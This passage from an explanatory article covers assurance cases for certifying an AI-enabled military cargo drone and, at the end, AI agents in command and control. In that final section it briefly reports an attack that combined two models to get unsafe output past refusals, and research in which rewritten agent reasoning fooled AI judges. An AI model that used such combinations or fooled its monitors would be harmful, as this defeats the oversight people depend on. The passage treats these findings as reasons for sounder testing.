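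| The same at night | 1 miss in 473 | The bound is just under 1% | Approaches on the same night are too alike to count separately |
| The same in dust or snow | 14 misses in 473 | None, because the measured rate is 3% | The sub-claim is false |
| A "person" label leads to an abort in time | Build 15 passed every bench test, with full structural coverage | The tests check the requirements and exercise every condition in the code | The flights used build 14 |
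| Someone is in the zone on at most 1 landing in 1,000 | One occupied zone in 5,000 filmed helicopter landings | The bound is just under 1 in 1,000 | People may stay clear of a helicopter but not of a small drone |

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of doubt about a claim: that it is false, that its evidence is unreliable, and that it does not follow from the evidence. The 14 misses show that the dust-or-snow claim is false. The clock problem would make the clear-day evidence unreliable. The night doubt is that the claim may not follow from the recorded result, even if that result is correct.

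The team then investigates each doubt. It compares the recorder with satellite time and finds a drift of a hundredth of a second, too little to matter. For the change of build, it confirms that the new code acts only after an abort, that T1 gives the same response time on both builds, and that the drone behaves as before on a few repeat flights. It does not yet know how people behave around the drone, so it accepts that doubt and plans to film the landing zones once the drone is in service.

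The doubt about the night result is harder to dismiss. The team flew the approaches in groups of five, with each group at one site on one night. With the modest correlation assumed earlier (*ρ* = 0.1), the 473 approaches provide about as much information as 338 independent ones, and the bound rises above 1.2%. The same correction leaves the clear-day bound at 0.9%, still within the limit.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its authors have either dismissed each doubt or accepted it as residual. They should accept a doubt only if the claim still holds despite it. The night claim doesn't meet that condition, so the case supports landings only on clear days.

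*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and its possible effect, particularly when the team dismisses it. For the doubt about results from the same night, the record would include the value of *ρ*. If later trials showed that same-night results were unrelated, a reviewer could find the entry and reopen the question.

The abort code needs more than a count of passed tests, because no practical number of bench tests could establish the very low failure rate expected of Level A software. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that certifiers of commercial aircraft combine tests with prior confidence that the system has few or no critical faults. Suppose reviews, tracing and coverage make the certifier 95% confident that build 15 has no critical fault, and the code then completes 1,000 simulated aborts without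 failing. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty build would also have survived those 1,000. The chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is then:

0.05 × *x* × (1 − *x*) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × *x*)

This never exceeds about 1.3%, whatever the value of *x*. With no prior evidence, the chance would be about even by Littlewood and Strigini's rule.

### Does an assurance case only confirm what its authors believe?

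The 95% in that calculation is a judgement. If the certifier had started only 50% confident, the same perfect record would leave up to a 17% chance of failure. People who have spent years building a drone are likely to start with the higher figure.

This is part of a wider criticism of safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the safety researcher Nancy Leveson as probably the best-known critic. She argues that authors who set out to show a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the Nimrod crash as an example. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research that found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

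Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, quotes Leveson's claim that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. That comparison is weak evidence, since drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any rules. It would be better to compare accident rates in the same industry before and after it adopted safety cases.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of the argument about bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it a credible objection but reject others, such as the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* replies that a good case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes making this routine, with a documented search for defeaters and, where useful, a "countercase" arguing that the main claim is false. Outside reviewers also help,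 but they usually become involved late and only occasionally.

A developer can use a list of doubts to look thorough. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look stronger than it is. The drone's developer could list and answer 40 trivial doubts without ever mentioning people lying in snow. A countercase is harder to fake if someone outside the developer's firm writes it. For the drone, that person would use the same test data to make the best possible argument that it will land on somebody. If the countercase is more convincing than the case, the certifier should not sign.

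### Two frameworks for reaching the decision

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a three-phase process built entirely around claims. Its authors work for the US defence department's AI office and two research organisations. A programme first defines its claims and writes an assurance plan. It then repeatedly tests and improves the system until the people named in the plan accept the assurance case. Finally, it maintains the case while the system is in service.

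The process in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) follows the maturity of the technology through ten levels, from 0 (a research idea) to 9 (monitoring in service).

| | US framework | European process |
|---|---|---|
| Organised around | Claims about the system | Ten levels of maturity |
| Reviews | At the times set in the assurance plan | At the end of every level |
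| Fielding decision | Follows acceptance of the main case | At the end of level 8 |
| After a change | Reassess after major changes, at regular intervals and when new risks appear | Send changed components back to level 7 or earlier |
| Left open | Test methods, roles and acceptable risk | How the results combine into an argument |

The US framework is better for finding problems that fall outside each office's usual checks. Kapusta and colleagues describe cybersecurity testers who look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither notices that a printed patch could fool the robot's AI. A patterned tarpaulin might similarly hide anyone beside it from the drone. A claim that the drone detects people despite deliberate interference would give both offices a reason to examine this risk.

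The European process is more specific about what a team must have at each level. Level 4 requires real, representative data. At level 5, the team must explain how it divided an endless range of situations into scenarios, and analyse the risk in those it did not test. Level 7 adds a fixed "golden" dataset for comparing versions, and metamorphic tests, which check whether the output responds as it should when the input changes. Mirroring a picture of a landing zone, for example, should not change the label.

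At level 8, a model can also run in "shadow mode", receiving live data without controlling anything. This is an easy way to find software crashes and false alarms on the drone, but it would reveal little about how often the model misses people. If someone is in the zone on 1 landing in 1,000, 5,000 shadow landings would include only about five with someone there.

A programme could use the European levels as a timetable and the US claims to decide what the evidence must show. Neither guarantees independent review. Kapusta and colleagues leave each programme to assign roles, and at level 0 the European reviewer is usually the head of the research laboratory. The contract therefore has to specify who reviews the work and who pays the reviewer.

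### Which evidence serves which certificate

The same piece of evidence can serve several certificates. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook has a table matching six machine-learning issues to the certificates they affect. The version below is for the drone and leaves out the review for autonomous weapons, which doesn't apply, and the separate accreditation of data and models.

| Issue | Evidence from the drone | What each reviewer would look for |
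|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Picture counts by weather and posture | Safety and airworthiness: coverage; cybersecurity: poisoned data; responsible AI: bias and privacy |
| Work with people | Trials with supply troops | Safety, airworthiness and interoperability: how troops will use the drone; responsible AI: whether people can control it |
| Brittleness | Effect of small changes to a picture | Safety and airworthiness: predictability; responsible AI: reliability |
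| Robustness | The search for the worst scenes | Safety, airworthiness and cybersecurity: worst-case behaviour; interoperability: unexpected behaviour in combination; responsible AI: reliability |
| Vulnerability to attack | Trials with deceptive patterns | Safety and airworthiness: reduction of the risk; cybersecurity: hostile inputs; responsible AI: control |
| Development process | Records of training and conversion | Cybersecurity: the supply chain; responsible AI: traceability |

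This helps a programme plan its tests. One set of approaches with soldiers lying in snow can serve both the safety and airworthiness reviewers if they agree beforehand what to record.

The last row is incomplete because the guidebook's table lists no development-process issue under safety or airworthiness. The first conversion of M4 lost 6% of the people in snow, so the drone's safety reviewer should also ask for the conversion records. The table is a useful starting list, but a programme should add any issues found in its own hazard analysis.

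### Five possible decisions

A certifier can combine these decisions, for example by approving the drone for clear days and asking for more tests at night.

| Decision | Effect on the requirements | Effect on the trace matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | None | Freeze the matrix for F5 and build 15 |
| Approve for clear days only | Narrow the operating domain and add a rule against landing outside it | Keep the night and snow results, marked "not approved"; add tests of the new rule |
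| Require a monitor or a human check | Add requirements for the monitor or the person | Add a row and a test for each |
| Require more tests | None | Mark the night result "inconclusive" and link it to a new test plan |
| Refuse | None, unless the requirement itself was wrong | Keep the failures and link them to the defect |

On this evidence, the certifier should approve F5 for clear days, ask for a new night test with fewer approaches per night, and refuse approval for dust or snow. The supply troops expect half their landings to be on clear days, so the drone would still be useful.

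The Department of Defense supports such limited approvals, which it calls "task-based certification", and compares them to the way human trainees qualify for one task at a time. However, somebody has to enforce the limits. If they exist only on the certificate, a tired dispatcher may send the drone out at dusk, when it isn't approved to fly.

The programme therefore adds requirement H6, which says the drone must not begin a descent unless the sun is above the horizon and there is no dust or snow. The drone can work out the sun's position from its clock and location. Detecting dust and snow is harder and may need a report from the outpost. Testers have to check that the drone does not land after sunset and that it aborts if a dust cloud arrives halfway down.

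#### Recording a waiver

The assessor also noticed that the rotors turn for 20 seconds after touchdown. The programme adds requirement S5, that the rotors stop within five seconds of touchdown, but the developer can't deliver that change until build 17. The programme manager asks to use the drone in the meantime.

The Department of Defense's guidebook advises programmes to document the risk they will tolerate, and the acceptable range of behaviour, before deployment. For the rotors, a useful waiver would record:

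- the requirement, the build and the failed result;
- the hazard and its risk level;
- the temporary protection, here a line that soldiers may not cross until the rotors stop;
- who accepted the risk, and which user representative agreed;
- when the waiver ends, such as on delivery of build 17 or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

The matrix should still show S5 as failed, with a link to the waiver. The end date matters because soldiers in a hurry will eventually cross the line.

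#### Why a monitor needs its own tests

The certifier could approve use in dust or snow on the condition that the system has a runtime monitor that can override the image model. Suppose the developer adds a heat sensor that triggers an abort when it detects something warm in the zone. F5 misses 3% of people in these conditions, and the sensor alone misses 10%.

Thick clothing covered in snow can hide a soldier from both F5 and the sensor, so their misses may be related. If they were unrelated, both would miss the same person only 0.3% of the time, well within the limit. If the sensor misses half the people that F5 misses, the combined rate is 1.5%, and the drone still fails. The team has to fly the two together to measure the combined rate.

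The Department of Defense notes that this design requires tests of the monitor, of the safe behaviour it switches to and of the connections between the parts. The drone would need at least four more requirements:

- **H7:** the sensor detects a person early enough for the drone to abort.
- **H8:** it orders an abort on no more than 2% of descents to empty zones.
- **H9:** the drone aborts if the sensor stops reporting.
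- **H10:** neither the camera nor the sensor can cancel an abort that the other has ordered.

Without H8, a sensor that always ordered an abort would pass. The supposedly safe response, climbing away, also needs checking because it is dangerous when a helicopter is overhead or the battery is almost empty.

A person can do the monitoring instead, but that also needs testing. Under the guidebook, testers should measure whether information reaches the person in time, and whether the person stays effective when overworked, tired or bored. Boredom may be the main problem here. A remote supervisor who watches 50 landings a day would see an occupied zone about once every 20 working days. A one-hour trial with ten staged intrusions would test the supervisor on a much easier job.

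### What to retest after a change

An approval covers a particular system in particular conditions, and either can change. The AI guidebook treats the choice of which revised models need new validation as a judgement, which frequent retraining makes a regular burden. For the drone, the programme could agree on these rules before the first delivery:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to retest | What can carry over |
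|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Every result for the image model | The conversion, then flights in each approved stratum | Bench tests of the abort code, if its build and inputs are the same |
| New camera | The data requirements, the model's results and the time from picture to label | The same, plus the response time of the whole drone | Tests of code that uses no camera data |
| New theatre of use | The operating domain and the estimate of how often people enter the zone | Flights over local ground, in local weather, with local clothing | Bench tests, if the requirements still fit |
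| Supplier's model update | Potentially everything about that model | The same as for a retrained model | Only what a comparison of the two versions supports |

A move to a new theatre is the easiest change to overlook, because nothing in the drone changes. Every fingerprint still matches and no link in the matrix becomes suspect, even if the drone is now flying over pale rock that is in none of its training pictures. Under Kapusta and colleagues' framework, assurance lasts only while the system stays within its defined scope, so someone has to compare each new deployment with the domain table.

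A supplier can also update a model without notice, especially if the model runs on the supplier's own computers. The contract should fix the version, require notice of any change, and let the buyer keep the old version until testing is complete.

The European rule, which sends every changed component back to level 7 or earlier, is safer than relying on judgement but creates a lot of work for small changes. The Department of Defense suggests reducing that work through "code isolation", in which developers keep safety-critical code separate from the rest so that changes elsewhere need only limited testing. Once testers have shown that the separation works, the drone's developer could update the software that prints delivery receipts without repeating any flights.

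#### A better average and a worse night

Suppose the developer retrains the image model on thousands of new snow pictures and delivers F6. Before any flights, the team replays 3,000 recorded approaches, each containing a person or dummy, through both the old and retrained models.

| Recorded approaches | F5 misses | F6 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day (1,000) | 2 (0.2%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Night (1,000) | 4 (0.4%) | 15 (1.5%) |
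| Dust or snow (1,000) | 30 (3.0%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| **All (3,000)** | **36 (1.2%)** | **23 (0.8%)** |

F6 misses almost four times as many people at night as F5, yet a 1% limit on the overall rate would accept F6 and reject F5. Weighting the strata by expected use also favours F6, with 0.7% against 0.8% for F5.

The night result is unlikely to be due to chance. F6 missed the person on 12 approaches where F5 succeeded, and succeeded on only one where F5 failed. If the models were equally good at night and the approaches were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

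The drone is approved only for clear days, where F6 is no better, so installing it now would mean a new flight test for no benefit. F6 is still a good candidate for dust or snow. It missed six in 1,000, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 1.2%, so it would need a flight test in those conditions, and the team should look at snowy nights first.

The developer could also run both models and abort if either detects a person. On the recordings, both missed the same person on only three night approaches, and they shared at most six misses in dust or snow. Running both would need more computing power and would probably cause more false aborts. The combination would also be a new system, with its own requirements and flight test.

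### When the system is an AI agent

An AI agent is harder to certify than the drone's image model, which produces the same output for the same picture until someone replaces it. An agent combines a model with memory, tools and a program that lets it carry out a task in many steps. In June 2026 the US defence department launched Agent Network, which is meant to use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

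Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing test methods can support such uses. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and identified eight assumptions that the practices rely on, in four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
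|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one; they know the inputs and the connected systems in advance | An agent devises its own actions, chooses its own sources and may gain new tools after certification |
| Stability | Repeated runs come from one stable process; results stay valid until someone changes the system; the goal stays the same | Early differences affect every later step; memory alters behaviour without a software change; the agent may reorder its priorities |
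| Composability | A part behaves in the whole system as it did in its own test | Agents exchange free text that no specification fixes in advance |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Agents can work too fast, and in too many places, for a person to follow |

One of the study's scenarios shows the problem with sorting behaviour into classes. An agent proposes moving two military units, a maintenance unit and a unit that is protecting the main force an hour before it attacks. A conventional test plan might treat both moves as "reassign a unit" and test only the harmless one.

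In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with less than 3% of an attacker's requests, but the attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using them together. Certifying each model separately would not have revealed the risk of combining them.

According to Richard and colleagues, the public record does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They consider narrower claims possible if the test methods mature. Suppose the army used an agent to plan the cargo drone's deliveries. The programme might try to show that:

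- the agent only proposes deliveries to 12 named outposts;
- testers can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final plan looks acceptable;
- separate software blocks any order to land outside the approved conditions;
- repeated runs on the same requests differ by no more than a stated amount.

The blocking rule is probably the easiest to test, because it is ordinary code with a definite right answer. Judging sequences of steps is much harder. Programmes may want to use another AI model as the judge, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They therefore think these judges are better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certification.

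They also propose that evidence should expire. For example, a delivery agent might store in memory that one outpost always keeps its landing zone clear, without recording whether it observed this or guessed it. That memory would change the agent's behaviour without changing its software, so version control would not trigger a new test. The agent's approval could end after 90 days, when it gains a new tool, or when its behaviour moves outside the tested range. A named person would be responsible for acting on each of these triggers.

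The team could detect such a change by keeping a frozen copy of the agent as certified, giving the frozen and current versions the same sample of live requests, and comparing their answers. A baseline that updates itself would be less reliable, because a slow decline can become part of the baseline. Nobody has established how large a difference should end an approval, so the 90 days and the tested range would both be matters of judgement.

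Richard and colleagues tested no agents and mostly inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these weaknesses, and many of the proposed solutions come from early research that nobody has tried in military command. They also did not assess methods for showing that human supervision works. If the delivery agent's approval depends on an officer checking each plan, the programme needs separate evidence that the checks work, such as how many deliberately unsafe plans officers reject during a normal shift.
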